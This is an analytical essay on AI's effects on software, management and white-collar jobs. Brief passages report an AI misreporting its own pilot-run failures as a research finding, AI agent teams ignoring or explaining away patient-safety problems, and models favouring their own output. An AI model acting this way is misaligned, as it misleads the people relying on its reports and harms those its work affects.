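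The opposing argument is that agents have automated the work that people can specify, and that the rest is hard because nobody has written it down. Scores fell when Cognition made its tasks larger and its standards stricter. Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 47.5% to 26.3% and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, from 44.2% to 17.7%, which left both much further behind Opus 5.5. More computing doesn't always help. At its maximum effort setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than it did one setting below. Extra thinking can't recover a fact about the client that is in neither the code nor the request. As long as someone must check every change, the time spent checking limits the gain, however good the agent becomes.

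The trend in scores makes it unlikely that many developers will still type most of their own code in 2028, but it is much less clear that they will have stopped reading the code.

The most informative measurement would be the human hours behind each change a company accepts, including the time to write the request, review the result and repair later failures. That number should keep halving every few months if full automation is near. If the last part of the work is the hardest to automate, it should level off at roughly the time a review takes, even as AI's share of the code approaches 100%. Companies could already collect much of this data. Franzen suggests they track how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the agent.

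Better experiments would also help. Becker and colleagues suggest paying developers more for short, intensive trials, giving everyone the same fixed job, or having each participant use AI for either every job or none. The last option would stop developers from withholding particular jobs from the study, but those who refuse to work without AI still wouldn't sign up. The clearest sign would be a company that let agents change its payment system for a year, with no developer reading the changes, and had no more failures than before.

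## How much product and middle management AI can do

AI can write most of the documents that product managers and middle managers produce, but nobody has yet shown that it can do either job. There is also less evidence than for software. Researchers have tested how well AI handles managers' documents, does open-ended research and manages other AI agents, but they have rarely tested it managing people.

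| Task | What AI does in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relaying information | Most drafting, summarising and scheduling | Large tests of finished documents |
| Learning from customers | Sorts and summarises what they wrote | Little on interviews |
| Setting priorities | Ranks options, but often misjudges what matters | A trial at one research group |
| Choosing what to build | Suggests plausible ideas, few of them ready to use | The same trial |
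| Assigning and checking work | Does both for other AI agents, with gaps | An experiment with AI teams |
| Coaching | Answers questions and criticises drafts | Very little |
| Answering for results | Nothing | A matter of law and custom more than ability |

### Reports, summaries and calendars

Managers spend much of the week passing information along. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can organise a calendar, update customer records, research a question online and draft a summary. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task.

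The best-known test of AI on office documents is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, several of them managerial. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared AI's result with a human expert's, usually without knowing which was which. They judged Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the expert's 47.6% of the time. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and current models are newer. Results varied widely by occupation, from some where every model did badly to others where several came close to the experts.

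A manager who uses such a document still has to read it. GPT-5 produced its results about 90 times as fast as the experts, who needed 404 minutes on average, but assessing a result took 109 minutes. GPT-5 won 39% of the comparisons. An expert who checks every result and redoes the losing ones would therefore spend about 355 minutes per task (109 + 0.61 × 404), a saving of about 12%. At an 80% success rate, the time would fall to 190 minutes. The true saving may be smaller, because the tasks may be shorter than the experts said. They reported a median of five hours, whereas *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives 2.34 hours.

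GDPval also leaves out most of what makes management difficult. Its instructions contain all the context, and it excludes work that depends on talking to other people or on knowledge nobody has written down. A manager who has to find out why a release is late may spend an hour writing the report and two days on the conversations behind it. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* points out more generally that GDPval measured tasks, not jobs.

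### Customers, priorities and what to build

AI can read ten thousand customer complaints and group them by subject far faster than any product manager. It is less clear whether AI can interview a customer and find the problem behind the complaint. For example, a customer who asks an online shop for a bigger discount may be annoyed that the delivery charge appears only on the last page of the checkout.

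One experiment in GDPval comes close to testing this difficulty. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The model is old by now, but product managers usually start with even less context and have to find the relevant complaints themselves.

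In a more recent test, Epoch AI tried to automate its own work. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in October, including designing graphics, planning research and writing short reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, then had one attempt without human help. Epoch's staff marked the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague.

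Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. The models did well on coding and data analysis, but worse on work that required judgement. They could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments.

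While running a pilot experiment, Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A product manager who made the same mistake might mislead anyone relying on their conclusions, for example by reporting that customers dislike split payments when the button for them was broken.

In November Epoch AI tested newer models, and again none met its standard for employees. According to Hong, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the key findings. Picking out the few facts that matter is a large part of setting priorities, so the last weakness matters more for product managers than for developers.

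The scores are a poor guide to how close the models are to being useful without supervision. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten in about 1% of attempts. That rises to 14% if it meets each requirement 82% of the time, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. So a model can improve for years while rarely completing a task, then suddenly start completing it most of the time. Epoch saw this happen with simple charts, and removed that task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try. The remaining tasks therefore understate what AI can do in this kind of work.

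Even with a perfect list of priorities, a product manager still has the unpleasant job of telling the sales director that the promised redesign will have to wait. None of these tests measures how well AI handles such conversations.

### AI in charge of a team

AI agents already assign work to one another, so researchers can study AI managers directly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built teams of one project manager and eight coders, all agents running the same Anthropic model. The project manager read the request, divided it into eight parts and gave one to each coder.

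In one experiment the team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and any patient with sepsis whom the program missed would die. The team's goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

It couldn't meet both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445, but the $1,000 budget covered treatment for only 14. Every program therefore traded lives against money, and Srinivasan and colleagues compared the trade-off a team made with the one the same model made alone.

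Teams running Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the model alone. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and no more than about five for the two weakest models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a more capable model doesn't reliably make a team better or worse.

Much of the gap came from agents keeping to their own part of the job. They were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe, and when they did see a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's responsibility. Group chats, reviews of each other's code and telling coders to report safety concerns to the project manager did not reliably help. The most reliable fix was to have the project manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and make one coder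 responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code.

Most experienced managers would recognise both the problem and the fix. The experiment is evidence that an AI manager can leave a gap that a good human manager is supposed to close. But the fix took only some extra instructions, which a company selling AI teams could build in. It is harder to know in advance which responsibility to assign. The researchers knew that safety was the issue, but at the online shop it might be refunds, privacy or a promise to one large client.

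A manager who checks work also has to compare versions fairly and decide which one to use. Hong reports that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so an AI manager might choose the worse version.

### Coaching and answering for results

AI can usefully coach staff by explaining unfamiliar code to a developer at any hour or criticising a product manager's draft plan. But there is very little evidence on whether it can tell that a developer's work has slipped because a parent is sick, or persuade someone to take on a job that frightens them.

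Better models don't automatically bring AI closer to answering for results, however. When experts reviewed the GPT-5 results that had lost in GDPval, they rated about 3% catastrophic, meaning dangerously wrong or harmful, such as recommending fraud. That is about 2% of everything GPT-5 produced. Somebody has to answer for a document like that if it reaches a client, and firms haven't settled who. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) summarises a Conference Board survey of 775 business leaders, which found that responsibility for leadership decisions about AI was often inconsistent or unclear.

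How exposed management looks therefore depends on whether one counts tasks or whole jobs. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 task descriptions on features such as how much data exists and how much unwritten knowledge the tasks require. Management came out among the most exposed occupations. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but he defines AGI as matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He says this leaves out dealing with other people, as well as most actual jobs. Even if an AI met his definition and Schaal's index were right about the tasks, a firm might still want a person to run its meetings.

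### Two ways to need fewer managers

AI can reduce the number of managers at a firm by helping each one supervise more people, or by leaving fewer people to supervise. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers and every manager has at most eight direct reports. It needs 125 managers for the workers, 16 for those managers, two for those 16, and one at the top.

| What changes | Workers | Reports per manager | Managers in each layer | All managers |
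|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 8 | 125 + 16 + 2 + 1 | 144 |
| AI helps managers | 1,000 | 16 | 63 + 4 + 1 | 68 |
| AI replaces workers | 300 | 8 | 38 + 5 + 1 | 44 |
| Both | 300 | 16 | 19 + 2 + 1 | 22 |

It would be hard for AI to help managers this much. If a manager spends five hours a week on each of eight people, three on reports and scheduling and two on conversations, that takes 40 hours. With 16 people, the manager has only two and a half hours for each. If the conversations stay the same length, AI has to cut reports and scheduling from three hours to half an hour per person. Current tools could conceivably do that, provided the manager doesn't spend the saved time checking their output.

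Replacing workers removes more managers in this example, and it requires only an AI that can do most of the workers' jobs. So middle managers in a software company could lose their jobs because of coding agents even if AI never learns to coach or settle a dispute, which means AI's weakness at management protects them less than it seems to.

The two cases look different in a company's records. Managers' share of all staff falls if AI helps managers, in this example from 12.6% to 6.4%, but barely changes if AI replaces workers, because both groups shrink together. The number of managers a firm has cut is therefore not enough to tell which case applies.

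### What firms have done so far

In October 2024 the research firm Gartner forecast that "through 2026" a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure and eliminate more than half of their middle management positions. Rediff's *20% of organizations will use AI by 2026* (2024) lists scheduling, reporting and monitoring performance as the tasks AI would take over. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Gartner's analyst also expected AI to make lower-level workers more efficient. In the example above, a cut that large would leave each remaining manager with roughly twice as many direct reports, unless the firm also lost workers.

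The forecast has only weeks left to run and has probably failed. If it had come true, and the organisations making the cuts employed a fifth of all middle managers, the number of middle managers would have fallen by more than a tenth. In May 2025, about a quarter of the way through the forecast period, Slack-Jorgensen (2025) wrote in *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed* that middle managers were still a growing share of the American labour force. A drop could have come later, but in October 2026 the leaders in the Conference Board survey were still describing cuts as a future possibility. They seem to find it easier to imagine AI doing the jobs of people below them, as 38% expected AI to mean fewer middle managers and 4% expected cuts among top executives.

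The strongest evidence on the other side is a Korn Ferry survey reported in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026). About 41% of employees said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year. Trimming a layer can be a small change, so this isn't necessarily more than Gartner predicted. The 1,000-worker company would lose only 1.4% of its managers if it abolished its layer of two managers and had the 16 below them report to the head of the company.

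Several large firms have cut layers of management, but it is much harder to show that AI was the cause. Fast Company's *AI and the death (and rebirth) of middle management* names Dell, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and in September 2026 the Israeli news site Walla named Visa, Amazon, Meta and Uber. Meta began removing layers in 2023, after hiring heavily during the pandemic and before AI agents could do much office work. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in September 2024 to raise the ratio of other employees to managers by at least 15% within about six months. If the number of other employees stayed the same, that would mean at least 13% fewer managers. Jassy blamed too many meetings and layers of approval, and didn't give AI as a reason.

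A company may try to please investors by crediting AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or try to keep its staff calm by not mentioning AI. To show that AI was responsible, researchers would have to compare similar departments with and without the tools, and check whether managers with the tools supervised more people without staff leaving or projects falling behind schedule. The failed forecasts from 1958 onwards are a reason to ask for that comparison before crediting AI.

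Some firms are also merging product management with engineering, though examples are harder to find than announcements about management layers. LinkedIn said in late 2025 that it would replace its training programme for associate product managers with one for "product builders", who also learn to code and design. This keeps an entry-level job but requires beginners to learn more skills.

### If code becomes cheap

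Some people in the industry expect AI to make product managers more valuable, because if anyone can have software built in an afternoon, the difficult part is deciding what is worth building. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI lab Google Brain, said in 2025 that one of his teams had proposed having twice as many product managers as engineers.

The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose a feature at the online shop takes a product manager one week and developers eight weeks in total, so that one product manager keeps eight developers busy. If AI doubles the developers' speed, one product manager keeps only four busy. The shop can hire a second product manager and build twice as much, or keep one and let four developers go. Either way, product managers become a larger share of the team. But if AI also halves the time a product manager needs per feature, the ratio returns to one for eight. Developers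 who save half their week may also start making these decisions themselves, in which case a shortage of the skill would not mean a shortage of product managers.

The usual reply is that AI will also learn to decide what to build. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit*, which covers research by Mertens and colleagues, describes AI as improving broadly across workplace tasks, and the leading Claude model's score at Epoch rose by 17 points between October and November. But OpenAI's leading model stayed at 65%, so this kind of judgement doesn't seem to improve with every release.

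Learning from results is also slow. Suppose 3% of the shop's visitors buy something, and the shop wants to know whether a new checkout page raises that to 3.3%. By the usual statistical rule, it must show each of the two versions to a little over 50,000 visitors. With 5,000 visitors a day, the test takes about three weeks. A company with a hundred million daily users could run many such tests at once and train a model on the results, so AI may learn small product decisions there first. But even the largest company decides whether to enter a new market too rarely to learn from those decisions in this way.

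When AI can write code quickly, an online shop can build two versions of a checkout page in an afternoon and test both, so it also has less need for someone who can predict which will sell more.

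## Whether capable AI reduces white-collar jobs

Amodei's hopeful forecast, in which AI does 90% of a job and people stay employed doing the rest, depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand (e). A 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5% if e is 0.5, and by about 1.5% if e is 1.5.

Suppose AI takes over 90% of the hours that go into a piece of software, and the price falls in step with the labour cost, to a tenth of what it was. Customers then buy 10^e times as much software. Each piece takes a tenth of the human hours, so:

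employment = 10^e ÷ 10 = 10^(e − 1) times its old level

The table shows employment as a percentage of its old level for this and other shares of the work.

| Share of hours AI does | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 100% | 141% |
| 90% | 32% | 100% | 316% |
| 99% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If AI does 90% of the work, employment can fall by 68%, stay the same or roughly triple, depending on e, but if AI does all of it, employment is zero in every column. So even if two people agree that e is 1.5, one may forecast about three times as many developers in 2036 because they expect people to still be checking changes and settling disputes, while the other forecasts none because they expect AI to do those things too.

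The 1,000% in the table is unrealistic because customers would have to buy a thousand times as much software, and they would run out of uses for it first. Elasticity usually falls as people get enough of something, so an occupation could grow while AI does half its work, then shrink well before AI does all of it. Programming jobs roughly tripled while tools improved, as we would expect with an elasticity above 1. But computers were also getting cheaper and the economy was growing, so we can't infer today's value of e from this history.

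The formula also assumes that labour is the only cost. If developers account for half of a firm's costs, making them ten times as productive lowers the price by only 45%, and the firm would need an elasticity of about 3.9 to keep them all. Middle managers are more vulnerable because they account for a smaller share of costs. If managers make up 10% of costs and AI does 90% of their work, the price falls by 9%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by about 15%, and the firm needs roughly 12% of its managers unless it finds new work for the rest.

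### Tasks that hold up the rest

When AI speeds up some tasks, the other tasks limit how much a firm can produce. Agents could write ten new features a week for the online shop, but if its payment provider takes three weeks to approve each change to the checkout, most of those features will have to wait. The person who can get the approvals becomes more valuable to the shop.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, builds this into a model of the American economy. The model treats tasks as complements, meaning that firms can't easily replace an expensive task with a cheap one. It uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so if one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use only about 0.5% more of it relative to the other.

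Suppose two sets of tasks each make up half of a product's cost, and AI cuts the cost of one set by 90%. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the other set's share of spending rises from 50% to about 76%, which benefits the people who do those tasks. If the elasticity is above 1, spending moves towards the automated tasks instead. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

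Nearly every job still seems to include tasks that AI cannot do. Lichtenberg describes a July 2026 essay by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who found no occupation in the US government's catalogue for which Claude handles every task. He also found that people who know more about a field succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it fails. These findings reflect the systems of mid-2026 and how people had learned to use them, and the remaining tasks protect a job only until AI can do them too.

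### Liability, reorganisation and running costs

A firm may keep an employee for a task that AI can do because the AI's mistakes could be expensive. Suppose a human review of each change to a shop's payment system costs $100 and catches every serious fault. If one unreviewed change in 2,000 would cause a $500,000 loss, the expected loss is $250 per change, so the review is worth paying for. If better agents reduce the rate to one in 10,000, the expected loss falls to $50, which is less than the review costs. A regulator or an insurer could still insist on the review, so liability can delay replacement even when replacing the reviewer would save the firm money.

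Reorganisation also takes time because the hours AI saves are spread across many people. If AI saves each of ten developers four hours a week, the firm has saved the equivalent of one full-time job, but it still needs all ten developers. To cut a position, it has to redistribute one developer's work among the other nine, who then have to learn code they have never touched. It is easier to let everyone use the four hours for something else.

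Running costs slow adoption too, but once firms adopt AI, an expensive system is worse for jobs than a cheap one because the price of the work falls less. If AI does 90% of the hours and costs a fifth of the old wage bill, the price falls to 30% of its old level, compared with 10% if AI were free. With a price elasticity of demand of e = 1.5, employment then drops by 39%, whereas with free AI it would triple.

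### What happened to Danish workers

The most precise evidence on pay and hours comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys of individual workers to government records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) compares people who used AI chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. This difference-in-differences design removes gaps that already existed, which matters because chatbot users earned more than non-users even before they had chatbots.

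The 2026 version of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* covers 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development and marketing, with monthly records up to December 2024. Chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours, either for the workers who used them or for the workplaces that adopted them. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%, which would be $1,200 a year for someone earning $60,000.

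Low adoption can't explain this result. About 43% of the workers had employers who encouraged chatbots, and only 6% had employers who banned them. When employers encouraged chatbots, provided company tools and offered training, 93% of workers used them. Nearly one in five users reported saving more than an hour on days when they used a chatbot.

About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had taken on tasks that hadn't existed before, such as checking AI's output or fitting chatbots into how their office worked. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who did than for other Danish workers, but they were too few to change average earnings.

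The Danish study is good evidence that people can save time with AI for two years without any effect on their pay or hours. It is much weaker evidence about agents, because its records end before coding agents could do much on their own. It also compares adopters with non-adopters, so it would miss any effect that lowered pay equally for both groups.

### American jobs up to November 2026

Official US statistics show no sudden loss of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 4 December, put unemployment at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. But payroll employment fell by 6,000 from October. Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026) reports that economists had mostly expected a gain of more than 90,000.

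Unemployment is low even though there is almost no job growth. One economist Carbonaro quotes explains that many Americans are retiring and fewer immigrants are arriving, so the country needs fewer new jobs to keep everyone employed. Unemployment is therefore a less sensitive warning sign than it was a decade ago. Pay also lagged behind prices, with average hourly earnings up 3.0% over the year and inflation near 4%. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, because they cover nurses and builders as well as office staff.

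Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale look for AI's effect in the mix of occupations. They reason that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the jobs it can do best would employ a shrinking share of workers. For example, if 20 of every 100 workers have office jobs and five of them become electricians, unemployment doesn't change, but the share of workers in office jobs drops from 20% to 15%. Their first report, from October 2025, covered the 33 months since ChatGPT's launch and found that the mix was broadly stable, according to an article they wrote for the think tank Brookings.

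Research was still finding no clear link between AI use and employment on 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Estimates of which tasks AI could do can differ greatly from what has happened to jobs. The same article reports, for example, that Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that a team of about ten using AI could do much of the council's analytical work.

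McCrory compared unemployment across occupations and found that workers whose jobs contain many tasks people automate with Claude had fared no worse than workers in less exposed jobs. He concluded that AI had so far had no significant effect on the American labour market, and he didn't expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

His conclusion is hard to reconcile with his chief executive's warnings, which makes it more credible than the good news companies usually share. But comparisons like this can miss moderate effects. In March, Fortune (2026) described earlier Anthropic research that could clearly detect a doubling of unemployment, from 3% to 6%, in the most exposed quarter of occupations. If those occupations employed a quarter of the workforce, that would add about three quarters of a percentage point to national unemployment. A rise from 3% to 3.4% would be much harder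 to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation but would still put thousands of people out of work.

Payroll records lead to a similar conclusion about total employment. Fortune (2026) reported in June that employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by just 0.2% in the year to April, based on data covering about one in six American workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which works with these records, sees no widespread job loss across the economy but finds a growing gap for young workers in exposed jobs.

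### People who lose an office job take longer to find another

Employment can fall without extra layoffs if firms stop replacing people who leave. Kaymak found signs of this in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, November 2026). Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't leaving or losing jobs any faster.

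In a stable labour market, the two rates determine unemployment:

unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

Here s is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find a job. Korinek and colleagues put s at 0.63% for white-collar workers and their normal unemployment rate at 2.9%, which implies that f is about 21%. If f falls by a quarter, unemployment rises to 3.8% with no additional layoffs. Anyone who measures AI's effect by adding up announced job cuts would miss this increase.

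In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond economists Borovičková and Macaluso found the same slowdown. They compared people who are almost always employed with people who are unemployed more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the monthly chance of finding a job fell by 13 percentage points for the first group and only 2 points for the second. Recessions usually lower it for both groups, as in the one that began in 2007, when it fell by 19 and 10 points. Since 2023, workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programmers, financial analysts and engineers, have had the largest declines.

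Their follow-up, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), measures how much this matters nationally. Steadily employed people in exposed occupations account for at most about a third of the overall fall in the rate at which people leave unemployment, while workers in less exposed occupations account for about half. So even if AI caused the entire decline among exposed workers, most of the overall fall would have other causes.

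Borovičková and Macaluso think AI is the main reason that steadily employed workers have fared unusually badly. The timing makes this doubtful, because the gap opened in 2023, when chatbots could draft an email but couldn't repair a checkout. The scores they use for jobs' exposure to AI also come from the wording of patents and were published before ChatGPT existed, so they may partly pick out jobs that differ in other ways. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates then rose sharply, which made new projects more expensive to finance. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) favours interest rates as the explanation. It quotes reports gathered by the regional Federal Reserve banks in which businesses described AI's effect on employment as limited, though one IT services firm had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead.

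Kaymak and McCrory may disagree because Kaymak defines exposure by what AI can do, while McCrory defines it by the tasks people actually automate with Claude. If an employer freezes hiring because it expects AI to do the work next year, the job could count as exposed under Kaymak's definition before it does under McCrory's. Other studies also conflict. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found higher earnings and little change in unemployment in exposed occupations, but it cites research by Dominski and Lee that linked greater exposure to lower employment and shorter hours.

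Together, these results make a modest slowdown in white-collar hiring quite likely, but they don't establish how much of it AI caused. None of them shows anything close to an occupation disappearing.

### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues used their model to calculate what could happen to American jobs by the start of 2030. They divide workers into two groups. The "cognitive" group is the 62% of workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs, and the other group is everyone else, from builders to cooks. The first four rows of the table are assumptions, and the rest are results.

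| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | Over 100% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker on the task | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| White-collar employment, change from mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| White-collar unemployment | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
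| White-collar pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Size of the economy, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

At November's level of employment, roughly half a million, 4 million and 22 million white-collar jobs would be lost in the three scenarios. Pay in other occupations rises in every scenario, by a third in the extreme one, because a richer economy needs more building and care work, which AI can't do in this model. People who have to change occupation lose out. Korinek and colleagues assume that changing is harder in the more dramatic scenarios, when many people are searching at once for jobs that don't exist yet. Managers and professionals may find it hardest. Of those who lose a job and find another, only 10% move out of white-collar work, compared with 28% of sales and office staff.

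Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, which are not forecasts. Their model takes as given that AI does 30% of all tasks by 2030 and calculates the consequences, whereas a forecaster would have to estimate how likely that is. The extreme scenario has large job losses because it assumes that AI advances quickly, mostly replaces workers and creates no new tasks for them.

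Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults and fed their answers into the model. The median answers gave results close to the substantial scenario, with about 4% fewer white-collar jobs. The scenario is therefore a fair summary of what the public expects, but that hardly makes it more likely to happen. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half.

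The actual outcome could fall outside the model's range in either direction. The model has no recessions, so it omits the further job losses that follow when laid-off workers cut their spending. It also leaves out advanced robots, which could compete for the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into. In the other direction, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model, reports that some economists who reviewed it questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what was already visible.

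The model's biggest limitation for these three jobs is that it treats all white-collar workers as one group. Developers, product managers, middle managers and receptionists all earn the same wage and face the same risk, so a 4% fall in white-collar jobs could mean 4% fewer of each, or half as many developers and little change for everyone else.

Other models give very different results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the economy can settle into one of three states. In the first, firms don't use AI. In the second, they use some and employment ends up 23% lower, with half the loss in the first five years. In the third, AI use grows without limit but employment barely falls, so more AI doesn't always mean fewer jobs in this model.

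### What the absence of job losses can rule out

The data count against the fastest forecasts. By late 2026, AI could already do many office tasks well, but total white-collar employment had barely changed, so firms were not replacing people as soon as AI could do part of their work.

Findings from current data are much weaker evidence about 2036 than about the present. A Brookings article on the state of this research calls them "necessarily weak signals about the future". In Korinek and colleagues' model, all three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. An economist in November 2026 would therefore see nearly the same statistics whether the economy was heading for 22 million lost jobs or half a million.

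Suppose someone considers the modest and extreme scenarios equally likely, and thinks the chance of seeing no clear effect by the end of 2026 is 95% in the modest scenario and 85% in the extreme one. If no effect appears by then, their probability for the extreme scenario should fall only slightly, from 50% to 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.95), or about 47%.

Researchers have also had little time to observe the newest systems. The November employment figures came about two months after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and a large company might take longer than that to approve the software, let alone reorganise a department around it. The other evidence here predates Astra. The Danish records stop nearly two years before its release, the Richmond data stop in March 2026, and McCrory wrote in July.

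If demand for software is elastic, developer employment could grow while AI takes over 50% and then 90% of a developer's work, and collapse only when AI learns to do the rest. A decade of rising employment would then not show whether the jobs will last, because that would depend on the tasks AI hadn't yet learned, so hiring figures from 2029 may be a poor guide to employment in 2036.

The share of work that AI does should give an earlier warning than unemployment. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI performed about 1.4% of all tasks in mid-2026. That share would have to double about every 28 months to reach 4% by the start of 2030, as in the modest scenario, or about every nine and a half months to reach 30%, as in the extreme one. At those rates, AI would be doing about 2% of tasks at the end of 2027 in the modest scenario and over 5% in the extreme one, while unemployment might still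 look normal in both.

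## Whether firms still need to train juniors

A firm usually pays beginners more than their work is worth and makes the money back once they become seniors. If AI can do a senior's work before then, the firm has paid for skills it will never use. So the argument against training juniors is sound if AGI arrives soon enough and firms then use it to replace their seniors.

*AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, an essay Drago now marks as out of date, describes how a large firm might automate itself from the bottom up. Drago assumes the first capable agents will work at about human speed, sometimes make mistakes and need a person to direct them. A firm with such agents keeps its analysts but hires fewer new ones. Better agents then take over the work of junior managers, and later of senior ones, until only the top executives are left. Firms normally hire beginners partly to find future managers. Drago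 thinks an observant firm will see that it has nobody left to promote and won't mind, because it expects to need few people at any level soon.

Two-thirds of the 58 American business customers that Anthropic interviewed said they were hiring less because of AI, according to *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026). Only two described eliminating a job that somebody held. One company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query the database themselves with AI. Neely objects that juniors learn which results to doubt by writing and defending such queries. Anthropic's customers use AI more than most firms do, so the share of firms hiring less because of AI is probably lower across the whole economy.

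A firm that stopped hiring wouldn't run short of senior staff for some time. Suppose its employees are spread evenly over 36-year careers and leave only when they retire. After ten years without hiring, it has lost 28% of them, and everyone who remains has at least ten years' experience. If AGI arrives in the eleventh year, the firm will have saved ten years of training costs and lost very little.

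But Drago deliberately gives no dates, and the argument depends on them. The gap between agents that can do an analyst's work and agents that can do the manager's could be two years or twenty.

### The case for hiring them anyway

If AGI still hasn't arrived after twenty years, the same firm has lost more than half of its staff, and its youngest employees are in their forties. It can hire from its competitors only if they have kept training juniors. Huxiu's *大厂的应届生名额，正在先让给AI 预算* (2026), a Chinese article on graduate hiring, reports that Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, warns of this problem, saying that in ten years there may be nobody who has gained experience. He has called replacing junior employees with AI one of the dumbest things he has ever heard.

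Other employers are hiring fewer juniors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in January 2026 that he still believed in campus recruiting because AI helps newcomers learn faster. Huxiu reports that ten months later he admitted Microsoft had slowed its hiring of graduates. He wanted to move existing staff into suitable roles first, and he expected every company to start using up its AI budget before adding another person. Microsoft's full-time staff had fallen by about 5,000 in a year, to 223,000, while its revenue grew by 18%. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the startup Wabi, no longer hires junior engineers, according to Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*.

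The executive in that headline is Clara Shih, who ran Meta's business AI group. She watched one or two people with AI agents do work that had previously involved researchers, designers, product managers and several kinds of engineer. Under pressure to deliver quickly, she began taking down entry-level job ads. She later left and founded a nonprofit that helps young people find work.

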